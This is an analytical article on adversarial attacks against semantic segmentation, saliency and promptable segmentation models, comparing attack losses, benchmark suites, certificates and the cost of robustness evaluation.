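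$$L = \sum_i \cos\big(\text{softmax}(f(x)_i),\, y_i\big) \cdot L_i$$

The label y_i is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Weighting pixels by this similarity involves no schedule to tune. For the four pixels above, the similarity is 0.83, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.05, so the misclassified pixel has little influence, but its influence never reaches zero.

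An implementation must either differentiate through the cosine or treat it as a fixed weight within each step. The printed formula takes the gradient of the whole product of cosine and cross-entropy. With two classes, this product is largest at p ≈ 0.4, so the attack would tend to hold pixels just beyond the decision boundary. Treating the cosine as a fixed weight gives a different attack that keeps pushing p towards zero.

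After 100 steps, CosPGD reduced DeepLabV3's mIoU on Pascal VOC to 0.005, compared with 2.15 for SegPGD and 7.01 for PGD. After three steps, the scores were 4.44, 6.76 and 10.69, respectively. Each step takes about the same time in all three attacks.

Agnihotri and colleagues also claim that CosPGD ranks models correctly after fewer steps than SegPGD. Longer attacks show that DeepLabV3 is slightly more robust than PSPNet, and the paper says CosPGD shows this after three steps, while SegPGD needs five. Its mIoU figures don't support this. After three steps of CosPGD, PSPNet has an mIoU of 7.03 and DeepLabV3 has 4.44. PSPNet is still ahead after five steps, and DeepLabV3 leads only at ten. Under SegPGD, DeepLabV3 already leads at five steps, with 4.86 against 4.70 for PSPNet.

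CosPGD's advantage over SegPGD also mostly disappears on robust models. Against an adversarially trained network from Croce, Singh and Hein, with a budget of 4/255 and 300 steps, CosPGD left an mIoU of 64.05 and SegPGD 63.80. At 12/255, CosPGD was ahead after 30 steps (14.79 against 16.11) but behind after 300 (12.66 against 11.27). CosPGD seems to do most of its damage early, which makes it a good choice when compute is limited.

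CosPGD has a practical advantage over SegPGD for saliency models because it doesn't require a definition of a "wrong" pixel. SegPGD works on a salient object mask if someone picks a threshold, but a fixation heat map has no natural threshold. If a model outputs one positive number per pixel, the CosPGD formula needs to be adapted, because the cosine between two positive numbers is always 1. Writing each output p as the pair (p, 1 − p) solves this. CosPGD may still have little benefit over PGD for heat maps. In untargeted attacks on optical flow, where a model estimates the motion at each pixel, the two attacks produced about the same average error. An attack can raise average error as much by changing a few values drastically as by changing all of them slightly.

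### The losses of the Segmentation Ensemble Attack

Croce, Singh and Hein took a different approach in 2023. Their Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) runs several losses separately on each image and keeps the worst result. Halmosi and colleagues list four:

- Balanced cross-entropy, which is SegPGD's weighted loss.
- Masked cross-entropy, which leaves out wrong pixels as DAG does.
- Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the distance between the predicted probabilities and the label.
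- Masked spherical loss, which lowers the correct class's score after dividing the pixel's vector of scores by its length. It also leaves out wrong pixels.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence needs no mask, and the reason is visible in its formula. For a label with a single correct class it depends only on p:

$$D_{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,2\log 2 + p\log p - (1+p)\log(1+p)\,\big]$$

It is 0 at p = 1 and rises to only log 2, about 0.69, as p falls to 0, whereas cross-entropy grows without limit. The gradient from a badly misclassified pixel therefore shrinks toward zero without any added weighting. The next table gives the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel's own margin in the four-pixel example, treating CosPGD's cosine as a fixed weight. Only the proportions within a row matter, because attacks that use the gradient's sign ignore its overall size.

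| Loss | p = 0.60 | p = 0.80 | p = 0.90 | p = 0.05 (wrong) | Wrong pixel's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy (PGD) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 58% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |
| SegPGD, λ = 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 13% |
| CosPGD | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 7% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 25% |

At p = 0.001, the pull under the Jensen-Shannon divergence would be only 0.003, while under cross-entropy it would be 0.999.

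The spherical loss addresses the vanishing gradients that occur when a model is extremely confident. The probability p of the correct class is then so close to 1 that the cross-entropy gradient is nearly zero and gives the attack almost no guidance. The spherical loss divides the score vector by its length, which removes the effect of large scores. For example, (3, 4) and (300, 400) both become (0.6, 0.8).

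SEA optimises each loss for 300 iterations with a modified APGD, a variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The modified version starts with a larger budget than the real one and reduces it in stages, projecting the perturbation into the smaller range each time. With a final budget of 8 grey levels, for example, it might begin at 16, where changing pixels' predicted classes is easier, and then keep as many pixels as possible misclassified as the budget shrinks. The larger budgets only provide a better starting point, and the final perturbation stays within the real budget.

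The attacks in SEA depend on the version of the paper. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) uses three, based on Jensen-Shannon divergence, masked cross-entropy and a balanced version of masked cross-entropy. The first two target pixel accuracy and complement each other at different budgets, while the third targets mIoU. Researchers who report SEA results in a benchmark should therefore specify which set of attacks they ran. Neither version includes a black-box attack. AutoAttack, which is used for classifiers, includes one to catch models whose gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* leaves adding one to future work, on the grounds that adversarially trained models don't usually have this problem. That is reasonable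 for those models, but a benchmark open to any defence can't assume that gradients will be useful to an attacker.

Croce, Singh and Hein reported an mIoU of 63.80 for a robust network under SEA at 4/255, with 1,200 iterations in total. Agnihotri and colleagues got 63.67 when they repeated the evaluation and 63.70 when they replaced SegPGD with CosPGD.

### PAdam and attacks on internal features

PGD moves every value by α in each step, even when the direction is uncertain. If the gradient at one value alternates in sign, the value moves back and forth by α without making progress. Halmosi and colleagues replace the sign step with Adam, a standard optimiser for training networks. Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of its square. A value whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by about a full step, while one whose gradient alternates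 barely moves. They run this projected Adam, or PAdam, for 200 iterations with a step size of 2/255 and clip to the budget after each update.

PAdam-CE maximises ordinary cross-entropy, without any special treatment of wrong pixels. PAdam-Cos minimises

$$\text{CosSim}\big(\text{OneHot}(y),\, F(x+\delta)\big)$$

where F gives the raw scores before softmax. Despite the name, it has little in common with CosPGD. CosPGD computes one cosine per pixel and uses it to weight the cross-entropy, but in PAdam-Cos the cosine is the whole loss. As written, the formula compares the full array of labels with the full array of scores. The attack therefore lowers the sum of the correct classes' scores relative to the overall size of the scores, and it can't gain indefinitely from any pixel because a cosine never goes below −1.

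Halmosi and colleagues (2024) evaluated a normally trained DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes, computing mIoU for each image and then averaging. The model scored 51.18 on clean images, 1.39 under PAdam-CE and 0.00 under PAdam-Cos. PAdam-CE's strong result suggests that a better optimiser with many steps can make up for much of the weakness of plain cross-entropy.

Halmosi and Jelasity's earlier CIRA attack targets a network's internal features instead of its output. Many segmentation networks consist of a backbone, which extracts features from the image, and a head, which turns them into labels. CIRA changes the image so that the backbone's features point in a random direction. The feature space has so many dimensions that this direction is almost certainly far from the original one. The attack needs no labels, and it takes little computation because it doesn't run the head. Their CIRA+ attack adds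 the cross-entropy of the output with equal weight. It takes more computation, but on some networks it was far more successful than either CIRA or PGD. Halmosi and Jelasity credit these attacks with exposing the weakness of the DDC-AT models.

### Searching for the smallest perturbation

All the attacks so far except DAG work within a fixed budget. Minimum-perturbation attacks fix the damage instead, for example:

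$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{at least 99\% of pixel labels wrong}$$

ALMAProx, an attack that Rony and colleagues published in 2023, solves this problem. It moves the constraint into the objective as a penalty that grows while too few pixels are misclassified. It then alternates between a gradient step on the penalty, which makes the model misclassify more pixels, and a "proximal" step, which shrinks the perturbation's norm. For the L-infinity norm, the proximal step trims the largest entries to a common magnitude. For example, it might turn the perturbation (3, 0, −4) into (3, 0, −3), which reduces the norm from 4 to 3. PDPGD, by Matyasko and Chau, also splits the problem this way but uses a different optimisation method. Its segmentation version has a separate constraint for every pixel.

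These attacks can succeed with very small perturbations. Halmosi and Jelasity show a street scene on which ALMAProx made a normally trained PSPNet mislabel 99.18% of the pixels with a perturbation of L-infinity norm 0.0011 on the 0–1 scale. That is 0.28 of a grey level, smaller than the smallest change an 8-bit image can store.

Such attacks give each image its own threshold, which tells a reader more than a score at one budget. To put them in a suite with a fixed budget, Halmosi and colleagues scale down any perturbation that is too large:

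$$\delta_{clip} = \delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\epsilon}{\|\delta\|_\infty}\right)$$

They print the formula with "max", but only a minimum keeps the perturbation within the budget. With a budget of 8, the perturbation (3, 0, −12) becomes (2, 0, −8). They do the same with whatever perturbation DAG has reached when it stops.

Scaling produces a weaker attack than the budget of 8 allows, whether the perturbation found is larger or smaller than that. If an image needs a perturbation of 12 before 99% of its pixels are wrong, the attack finds that perturbation and the scaling shrinks it by a third, but the search did not favour perturbations that still do a lot of damage at 8. If the image needs only 2, the attack's objective does not reward using the rest of the budget to flip the last 1% of the pixels. These attacks should therefore do well on weak models and badly on robust ones, and the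 Cityscapes results fit that. ALMAProx reduced the normal DeepLabV3's score from 51.18 to 1.87, and PDPGD reduced it to 1.48. On a version trained only on SegPGD examples, they reduced the score from 32.68 to only 30.53 and 31.87.

### The Erosion Attack

SegPGD treats all correct pixels alike, although some are much closer to flipping than others. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, choose the vulnerable ones first. Their attack, EroSeg, starts with pixels that are correct but have a confidence below 0.8, where confidence means the highest class probability. These tend to lie along object boundaries, in complicated textures and on small objects. The threshold then rises with each iteration t:

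$$\tau_t = 1 - (1 - 0.8)\,e^{-0.8t}$$

It is 0.91 after one iteration, 0.96 after two and 0.996 after five, so the attack soon includes nearly every correct pixel. The loss is cross-entropy over the selected pixels, weighted 0.7 for objects and 0.3 for background.

The attack starts with low-confidence pixels because of what Song and colleagues call perturbation smoothing. A segmentation network uses a pixel's surroundings to decide its label, so if an attack disturbs one spot in the middle of a stable region, the context can correct it. Flipping the labels of uncertain pixels first removes some of that support from their neighbours. The algorithm does not take distance into account. It proceeds from low to high confidence, so it moves inwards from an object's edges only where confidence rises towards the middle.

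Two experiments motivate the design, but both also have simpler explanations. In the first, attacking only correct pixels with a confidence of 1 had almost no effect. For a correct pixel with confidence p, the cross-entropy gradient on the correct class's logit has magnitude 1 − p. This is zero when p is 1, so an attack using this loss can't change these pixels whether they are robust or not. The spherical loss in SEA would be a fairer test. In the second experiment, attacking only the foreground did more damage than attacking the whole image. Damage was measured by mIoU on Pascal VOC, which averages over 21 classes, 20 of them foreground. The foreground classes therefore account for nearly all of the score, even though background makes up 74% of the validation pixels by Halmosi and colleagues' count.

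Song and colleagues report that EroSeg beat PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and the 2025 attack RP-PGD at every number of iterations from 3 to 50, and lowered mIoU to below 3% within ten. I would be cautious about that ranking, because Agnihotri and colleagues had reported that ten steps of CosPGD, with the same dataset and budget, lowered mIoU to 0.69% on DeepLabV3 and 0.41% on PSPNet. If EroSeg's score was only just under 3%, CosPGD must have been much less effective in the new comparison than in its own paper. The step size may be the cause. Song and colleagues list a setting α = 0.001 without defining it. If this is the step size on the 0–1 scale, ten steps can change a pixel value by at most 0.01, about a third of the budget, whereas CosPGD's published results used steps of 0.01.

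The paper is mainly about adversarial training, where EroSeg has a modest lead. Models trained on its three-step examples averaged 30.86 under attack, compared with 28.65 for existing methods. With seven-step training, the averages were 34.00 and 31.53. The test used a Carlini and Wagner attack and PGD with 10 and 20 steps. Gu and colleagues' PSPNet still scored 17.30 after 20 steps of PGD on Cityscapes, but it lost most of that by step 100.

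## How many attacks a suite needs

Whether three attacks are enough or a suite needs ten depends on what its makers want to conclude. Suppose s(x + δ) is a model's score on an image x after a perturbation δ from the allowed set Δ. A robustness benchmark tries to find the worst-case score:

$$s^*(x) = \min_{\delta \in \Delta} s(x+\delta)$$

An attack a returns one perturbation, δ_a, and the score after it is an upper bound on the worst case. Running more attacks and keeping the lowest score tightens the bound without making it exact. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can push the score below some value, which makes it a lower bound:

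$$s_{cert}(x) \;\le\; s^*(x) \;\le\; \min_a s(x+\delta_a)$$

A single attack is enough to prove that a model isn't robust if it lowers the score to zero. A high score after ten attacks is convincing evidence of robustness only if the attacks are strong.

### Certificates

One way to get a certificate is to limit how fast the network's scores can change. Let F(x) be the list of all class scores at all pixels, and suppose the network satisfies

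$$\|F(x+\delta) - F(x)\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_2$$

Such a network is 1-Lipschitz. If the correct class leads by a margin m at some pixel, the smallest change that flips the pixel lowers that class's score by m/2 and raises the runner-up's by m/2, which has length m/√2. All pixels share one perturbation budget, so the squares of these lengths must add up to at most ε².

Take four correctly labelled pixels and an L2 budget of 0.5, whose square is 0.25:

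| Pixel | Margin | Length needed to flip it | Square of that length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Flipping the first two pixels takes 0.10. Adding the third would bring the total to 0.28, which is over the limit, so no perturbation can flip more than two pixels and the accuracy stays at 50% or above. Checking each pixel separately would give a weaker guarantee of 25%, because any of the first three could flip alone. If an attack flips one pixel, the worst-case accuracy is at most 75%, so it lies between 50% and 75%. Only a better attack or a better proof can narrow that range.

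*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, from December 2025, builds a Lipschitz constraint into the network and derives guaranteed minimums for scores such as pixel accuracy, valid against every perturbation within an L2 budget. Randomized smoothing, an older method, runs the model on many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote at each pixel. If a class wins a share p of the votes under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, no perturbation with an L2 norm below σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the winning class, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, that limit is 0.32. The guarantee covers the voting procedure, not the original model, and it holds only with a stated probability because p is estimated from a sample.

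L2 guarantees of this size don't cover the usual attack budget of 8/255. Changing all 1.57 million values of a 1024 × 512 colour image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 39, nearly 80 times a budget of 0.5. At 8/255, attacks are still the main evidence about robustness, so a benchmark's conclusions depend on how strong the attacks are.

### Ten attacks on 22 robust models

Halmosi and colleagues were suspicious because published robust segmentation models scored about as well on clean images as normal ones, although robust classifiers usually lose some clean accuracy in exchange for robustness. Either this tradeoff did not apply to segmentation, or the attacks in the published evaluations were too weak.

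Their set has ten attacks with an L-infinity budget of 8/255: PAdam with two losses, the four SEA losses, ALMAProx, PDPGD, and DAG with two step sizes. PAdam runs for 200 iterations, the SEA attacks for 300 and DAG for up to 200. For each image, they keep the result of the attack that did the most damage.

Twelve of the 22 robust models, four each of DDC-AT, PGD and SegPGD, were trained on batches of half clean and half adversarial images. The other ten were trained on adversarial images only. Halmosi and colleagues trained eight of those, using PGD and SegPGD, and the other two came from Croce, Singh and Hein. Six normally trained models, included for comparison, brought the total to 28 models and 280 combinations of model and attack.

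None of the twelve half-and-half models kept more than 0.51% of its pixels correct or had an mIoU above 0.12, whether pooled or averaged over images. However, the original SegPGD models aren't public, so Halmosi and colleagues retrained them with the published code.

The ten models with fully adversarial training kept some robustness, but most lost much of their accuracy on clean images. On Cityscapes, a DeepLabV3 trained on SegPGD examples had a pooled mIoU of 33.32 on clean images, about half the normal model's 66.96, and 20.72 under the attack set. The smaller of the two models from Croce, Singh and Hein did much better on Pascal VOC, with 72.09 on clean images and 32.79 under attack, but it has a different architecture and started from a backbone that was already robust. Its image-wise mIoU fell further, from 74.07 to 13.20, because the attacks erased many small objects.

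The separate results for each attack show what a smaller suite would have reported. These are image-wise mIoU scores for three DeepLabV3 models on Cityscapes:

| Attack | DDC-AT, half adversarial | PGD, all adversarial | SegPGD, all adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.63 | 33.37 | 32.68 |
| DAG, step 0.001 | 45.29 | 33.51 | 32.80 |
| DAG, step 0.003 | 20.80 | 33.51 | 32.80 |
| PDPGD | 11.22 | 32.34 | 31.87 |
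| ALMAProx | 1.35 | 30.86 | 30.53 |
| PAdam-CE | 1.09 | 20.66 | 23.11 |
| PAdam-Cos | 0.64 | 22.58 | 25.40 |
| SEA, Jensen-Shannon | 0.74 | 17.15 | 25.14 |
| SEA, masked cross-entropy | 1.03 | 18.13 | 26.23 |
| SEA, masked spherical | 0.73 | 20.95 | 28.41 |
| SEA, balanced cross-entropy | 2.81 | 17.74 | 25.48 |
| Worst result for each image | 0.02 | 15.86 | 21.82 |

(The supplement by Halmosi and colleagues prints the same numbers beside attack names in a different order, with 45.29 next to PDPGD. The table in the main paper fits their text.)

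If the suite had included only small-step DAG, DDC-AT would have appeared robust, because it kept 91% of its clean score under that attack. It would also have ranked well above the two fully adversarial models, when it actually ranks below them. Under PAdam-Cos alone, DDC-AT's remaining score was 0.64.

On each of the two fully adversarial models, DAG's two step sizes give exactly the same score, which is slightly higher than the clean score. Most likely, DAG failed to reach its target and the code returned the images almost or entirely unchanged. That would also fit DDC-AT's score of 45.29, if 200 small steps were too few on most images. A suite should therefore log how often each attack fails and include the unperturbed image among the candidates so that a failed attack can't raise a score.

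The choice of attack also affects comparisons between models that have some real robustness. The SegPGD model leads the PGD model by 8.0 points under the Jensen-Shannon attack alone, by 2.5 under PAdam-CE alone, and by 6.0 under the full set.

### The worst attack for a dataset or for each image

There are two ways to combine several attacks into one number. A benchmark can average each attack's scores over the dataset and report the lowest average, or it can take the lowest score for each image and average those. Suppose there are two images and two attacks:

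| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack A | 10 | 60 | 35 |
| Attack B | 60 | 10 | 35 |
| Lowest for each image | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Choosing the worst attack for the dataset gives 35, and choosing it for each image gives 10. An attacker who can run both attacks will use whichever works better on the image at hand, so 10 is closer to the worst case. The per-image result can never be the higher of the two:

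$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \min_a s(a,n) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_n s(a,n)$$

The choice can also reverse a ranking. If a second model scores 30 on both images under attack A and 40 on both under attack B, its result is 30 either way. It ranks below the first model when the benchmark picks one attack for the whole dataset and above it when the benchmark picks one for each image.

The difference is smaller in the Cityscapes results. The best single attack leaves the PGD model with 17.15, and the per-image minimum is 15.86. For the SegPGD model, the figures are 23.11 and 21.82. Both differences are about 1.3 points, much less than the gap between a good attack and a bad one.

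The inequality holds for scores that are averages over images, but not necessarily for pooled mIoU, which adds up pixel counts over the whole dataset before dividing. Halmosi and colleagues choose the attack with the lowest mIoU on each image even when they report pooled mIoU, which doesn't always give the lowest pooled value. On Pascal VOC, their set leaves the fully adversarial SegPGD DeepLabV3 with a pooled mIoU of 6.20, while one of the SEA attacks alone leaves 6.15. For the fully adversarial PGD version of PSPNet, the figures are 5.37 and 5.34. The differences are tiny, but they show that a per-image minimum is a worst case only for the score used to select the attacks.

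### Which attacks do the work

Halmosi and colleagues conclude that every attack contributes and that different models require different ones. They also counted how often each attack had the lowest mIoU on an image. For three robust models, the percentages were:

| Attack | PSPNet, SegPGD, Cityscapes | PSPNet, SegPGD, Pascal VOC | Smaller model of Croce, Singh and Hein, Pascal VOC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
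| PAdam-CE | 66.6 | 17.9 | 8.5 |
| PAdam-Cos | 5.6 | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| SEA, Jensen-Shannon | 14.4 | 31.6 | 45.8 |
| SEA, masked cross-entropy | 2.6 | 20.7 | 14.6 |
| SEA, masked spherical | 0.6 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| SEA, balanced cross-entropy | 10.0 | 12.3 | 24.9 |
| ALMAProx, PDPGD and both DAGs | 0.2 | 3.1 | 0.6 |

The second half of their conclusion is well supported, since PAdam-CE wins on two thirds of the images in the first column and on under a tenth in the last. The claim that every attack contributes is harder to defend for these models, because four of the ten attacks (ALMAProx, PDPGD and the two versions of DAG) together win on at most 3.1% of the images. As expected, attacks that don't aim at a fixed budget do badly on robust models.

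Four attacks (PAdam-CE and SEA with Jensen-Shannon, masked and balanced cross-entropy) win on 82% to 94% of the images in the three columns. Dropping the four that rarely win would probably change the robust models' scores very little. The counts can't prove this, because an attack may win rarely but by a wide margin. The right test is to remove one attack at a time and recompute the final score, which requires no new attack runs if a score was stored for every image and attack.

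ALMAProx is still useful for measuring the smallest perturbation that reaches the target error, and Halmosi and colleagues found it clearly the best attack for this. An open benchmark also has to cover defences that don't exist yet. The spherical loss is rarely the best here, but it is included to test extremely confident models, and none of these three models was built to be extremely confident.

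### Three attacks and 20 iterations

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* makes the opposite trade, testing many models with few attacks. Its segmentation half runs untargeted versions of PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD on 76 models, with 20 iterations, a step size of 0.01 and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Its summary score, the Reliability Measure, is a model's lowest mIoU on a dataset under any of the attacks, the same rule that gave 35 in the example above. In its notation, ℓ∞-ReM with a superscript 8 and a subscript 20 means an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and 20 iterations.

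All three attacks also take signed gradient steps on some version of cross-entropy, and they differ only in how they weight the pixels. A model that withstands one by flattening the gradient of cross-entropy will probably withstand all three. PAdam-Cos and the SEA attacks with Jensen-Shannon and spherical losses would give a more independent check.

According to SemSegBench, earlier studies found that stopping at 20 iterations is enough, especially for comparing models. The reasoning is that scores may still be falling at step 20, but the order of the models no longer changes. This is true if all the scores fall at similar rates.

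The results from longer attacks don't support that assumption for robust models. Gu and colleagues' adversarially trained PSPNet fell from 17.30 to 3.95 mIoU between 20 and 100 steps of PGD, a loss of 77%. The robust network from Croce, Singh and Hein lost only about a quarter of its score between 30 and 300 steps at 12/255, under the stronger of CosPGD and SegPGD. The two experiments used different settings, so their scores aren't comparable, but losses this unequal can easily change a ranking. A model that scored 12 after 20 steps and later lost a quarter of that would start behind Gu and colleagues' PSPNet but finish ahead of it, with 9 against 3.95.

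However, 20 steps would have been enough to rank the normally trained PSPNet and DeepLabV3 models under CosPGD, since their order changed between five and ten steps. Halmosi and colleagues give only final scores after 200 or 300 iterations, which can't show when the order of their models settled. The obvious check for a benchmark of this kind is to rerun a few of its models, including the most robust ones, for 300 iterations and see whether their order changes.

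The number of iterations hardly matters for most of the 76 models, because nearly all fail completely within 20 steps at 8/255. A 20-step attack is therefore enough to support the benchmark's main negative finding, that ordinary segmentation models aren't robust at this budget. The models differ more under the benchmark's L2 attacks.

Measurements by Halmosi and colleagues explain the collapse. Under their minimum-perturbation attacks, normal models were robust only below about 0.25/255, and DDC-AT and SegPGD models trained half on adversarial examples only below 0.5/255. The usual budget of 8/255 is about 32 times the first limit and 16 times the second. Models trained entirely on adversarial examples kept some robustness up to about 16/255. A benchmark therefore can't rely on a single L-infinity budget, since it needs budgets below one grey level to separate the weaker models and budgets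 of several grey levels to separate the robust ones.

SemSegBench treats adversarially trained models separately, and names DDC-AT and the models of Croce, Singh and Hein as attempts to fix the problem. It concludes that such training can help but that a large gap in reliability remains. The ten-attack results support both claims for the models of Croce, Singh and Hein, but only the second for DDC-AT, which had no measurable robustness left at 8/255.

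### What the extra attacks cost

The compute an attack needs is roughly proportional to the number of gradients it calculates. Three attacks with 20 iterations each need 60 gradients per image, or 30,000 for the 500 Cityscapes validation images. In the ten-attack set, the two PAdam attacks together need 400 gradients per image, the four SEA attacks 1,200, and the two DAG attacks up to 400. These eight attacks need up to 2,000 gradients per image, or a million for the dataset, and ALMAProx and PDPGD add more. The ten-attack set therefore needs over 30 times as much compute per model, which largely explains why one study covers 28 models and the other 76.

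Neither study gives its total GPU hours. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* states that most of its segmentation experiments each used one 40 GB GPU, while SegFormer and Mask2Former with large backbones needed an 80 GB A100 or an H100. Halmosi and colleagues call the cost of a wider study of training methods and architectures prohibitive.

Classifier benchmarks save time by running attacks one after another and dropping each image once an attack succeeds on it. This saves less time in segmentation because an image can be dropped only when its score reaches zero, and an attack that causes errors in 60% of the pixels still leaves 40% for the next attack. A single attack can reduce a weak model's score to zero, as PAdam-Cos did with the normal DeepLabV3. It therefore makes sense to run one or two strong attacks on every model first and use the remaining iterations on the models that survive.

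### Patches and universal perturbations

All of these attacks change every pixel a little and compute a new perturbation for each image. Patches and universal perturbations differ in one or both of these ways.

A universal perturbation applies the same pattern to every image. At a given budget, it can't do more damage than the best perturbation for each image separately, so a suite that leaves it out doesn't miss a worse case. But it represents a more practical attacker, who prepares the pattern in advance and never sees the image. A model that fails completely under per-image attacks may still resist one fixed pattern, and that resistance might matter more in a benchmark for cameras in public places.

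A patch can set its pixels to any value, so it falls outside the L-infinity budget. The scores in this section therefore don't bound the damage from even a 50 × 50 patch, which covers only 0.5% of a 1024 × 512 street scene. Since a patch also hides part of the scene, a benchmark should count only the damage outside the patch.

Halmosi and colleagues also mention attacks that delete some elements of the predicted scene but keep it plausible. Removing one pedestrian from a street scene barely changes the mIoU, so a set that always picks the attack with the lowest mIoU would never select that one.

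### Perturbed prompts: BREPS

Promptable segmentation models such as SAM, the Segment Anything Model, have a second input that an image attack never changes. They take an image and a prompt, such as a box around an object, and return a mask of that object. Their makers usually test them with a "tight" box computed from the true mask and sometimes shifted slightly. In *BREPS*, Moskalenko, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) measured how such models perform with boxes that people draw.

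The researchers recruited 2,500 people, half on desktop computers and half on phones, and showed them 500 images from ten datasets, seven of everyday scenes and three medical. Participants saw the image for three seconds, then only the target object for another three. They then drew a box from memory, so that the outline of the true mask would not guide them. This produced 25,000 boxes, 50 for each image. Mask quality differed between users by about 15 points of IoU on average, and how closely a box matched the tight bounding box only weakly predicted mask quality.

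Trying every box is impossible. A 1024 × 1024 image has about 10¹² combinations of four coordinates, and even boxes centred on the object need around a million runs of the model. Moskalenko and colleagues did the smaller search for a few objects and found boxes one pixel apart with very different masks. For the full benchmark, they treat the coordinates as the thing to attack and leave the image unchanged. In effect, the attack looks for the box B that solves

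$$\min_B \; \text{Dice}\big(f(I,B), M\big) - \lambda \log p(X)$$

Dice measures the overlap between the predicted mask f(I, B) and the true mask M. The second term keeps the box realistic, because otherwise the attack could move it off the object. X measures how far the box is from the tight one, and equals 1 minus their IoU, plus small penalties for a shifted centre and a different shape. If the tight box is 100 × 100 pixels and a user draws the right edge 10 pixels too far out, X is 0.092. The density p is a gamma distribution fitted to the users' boxes. It peaks at X = 0.095, so the box in this example is close to the most typical one.

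The realism term penalizes unlikely boxes but does not rule them out. With λ = 0.1, the attack selects a box at X = 0.5 over one at the peak if that lowers the Dice overlap by more than about 0.2. Under the fitted distribution, about 6% of users draw a box at least that far off, so such boxes are uncommon but realistic.

The benchmark covers 15 models and runs the attack twice, once for the worst mask and once for the best. Here are the IoU results for five of the models on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. The users' column covers the study's 50 COCO images, and the other columns cover all 800 objects.

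| Model | Users' boxes (spread between users) | Tight box | Worst box found | Best box found | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAM, ViT-H | 85.14 (12.63) | 87.48 | 74.72 | 89.03 | 14.31 |
| SAM-HQ, ViT-H | 86.90 (10.28) | 87.67 | 76.73 | 89.52 | 12.79 |
| SAM 2.1, Hiera-L | 85.45 (13.12) | 87.80 | 59.77 | 90.08 | 30.30 |
| RobustSAM, ViT-L | 52.70 (10.15) | 52.06 | 4.22 | 57.92 | 53.70 |
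| RobustSAM, ViT-H | 61.54 (5.88) | 34.15 | 23.37 | 37.49 | 14.12 |

The largest SAM and SAM 2.1 models differ little from each other on tight boxes or users' boxes, but they are 15 points apart on the worst boxes, a gap that an ordinary test would have missed. Over all models and datasets, the attack lowered the IoU by about 30 points compared with the tight box, while the best boxes raised it by about 3. RobustSAM, which was designed for degraded images, is evidently not robust to badly drawn boxes.

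The attack takes 50 steps and under two seconds per object for the smallest of the three SAM models on an A100 GPU. Running it in both directions on 1,000 objects takes at most a little over an hour. It is still only one attack from one starting point, the tight box. Its first step moves each coordinate by about nine pixels, which can easily jump over a bad box one pixel wide, so the true worst case may be lower. Adding several starting points would take little extra compute.

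Moskalenko and colleagues use the gap between a model's IoU on the best and worst box as their robustness score, which can make poor models look robust. The largest RobustSAM has the second-smallest gap of all 15 models on COCO, although its IoU is only 34.15 with a tight box. The IoU on the worst box avoids this problem, with the same model scoring 23.37 and SAM-HQ scoring 76.73.

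## Stored adversarial images and attacks computed for each model

The ten-attack set and BREPS compute new perturbations for every model under test. A stored suite contains perturbations computed once, on a model its makers chose, so testing another model only requires running it on the files. For 1,000 photographs with twelve perturbations each, that takes 12,000 predictions. A 200-step attack on the same photographs requires 200,000 gradients, each taking roughly as much compute as three predictions, so the attack needs about 50 times the compute. Stored files can also test methods without usable gradients, such as brain programming.

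Stored adversarial images are a white-box attack only on the source, the model they were computed against. Every other model's score depends on how fragile it is and on how closely it resembles the source.

### Three detectors attacked with each other's images

Wang and colleagues adapted DAG, which ignores pixels that are already wrong, to salient object detection. They computed perturbations on three networks (SRM, DGRL and PiCANet) and ran all three networks on each set of images. These are the maximum F-measures, with bold for networks that faced their own perturbations:

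| Perturbations from | SRM | DGRL | PiCANet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.817 | 0.831 | 0.848 |
| SRM | **0.263** | 0.780 | 0.842 |
| DGRL | 0.778 | **0.248** | 0.844 |
| PiCANet | 0.772 | 0.799 | **0.253** |

PiCANet appears to be the most robust of the three networks when they are tested on adversarial images computed for SRM or DGRL. On images computed for PiCANet, it comes last by more than 0.5. Users of the Olague suite get this second comparison from its FGSM files, because those were computed for PiCANet. When each network is tested on images computed for it, the three perform almost equally.

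The survey's random changes show how mild the transferred attacks are. The table gives the loss in F-measure:

| Change to the image | SRM | DGRL | PiCANet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own adversarial perturbation | 0.554 | 0.583 | 0.595 |
| Worse of the other two networks' perturbations | 0.045 | 0.051 | 0.006 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.014 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.08 | 0.297 | 0.402 | 0.148 |
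| Gaussian blur, σ = 4 | 0.229 | 0.365 | 0.175 |
| Conversion to grey | 0.042 | 0.026 | 0.039 |

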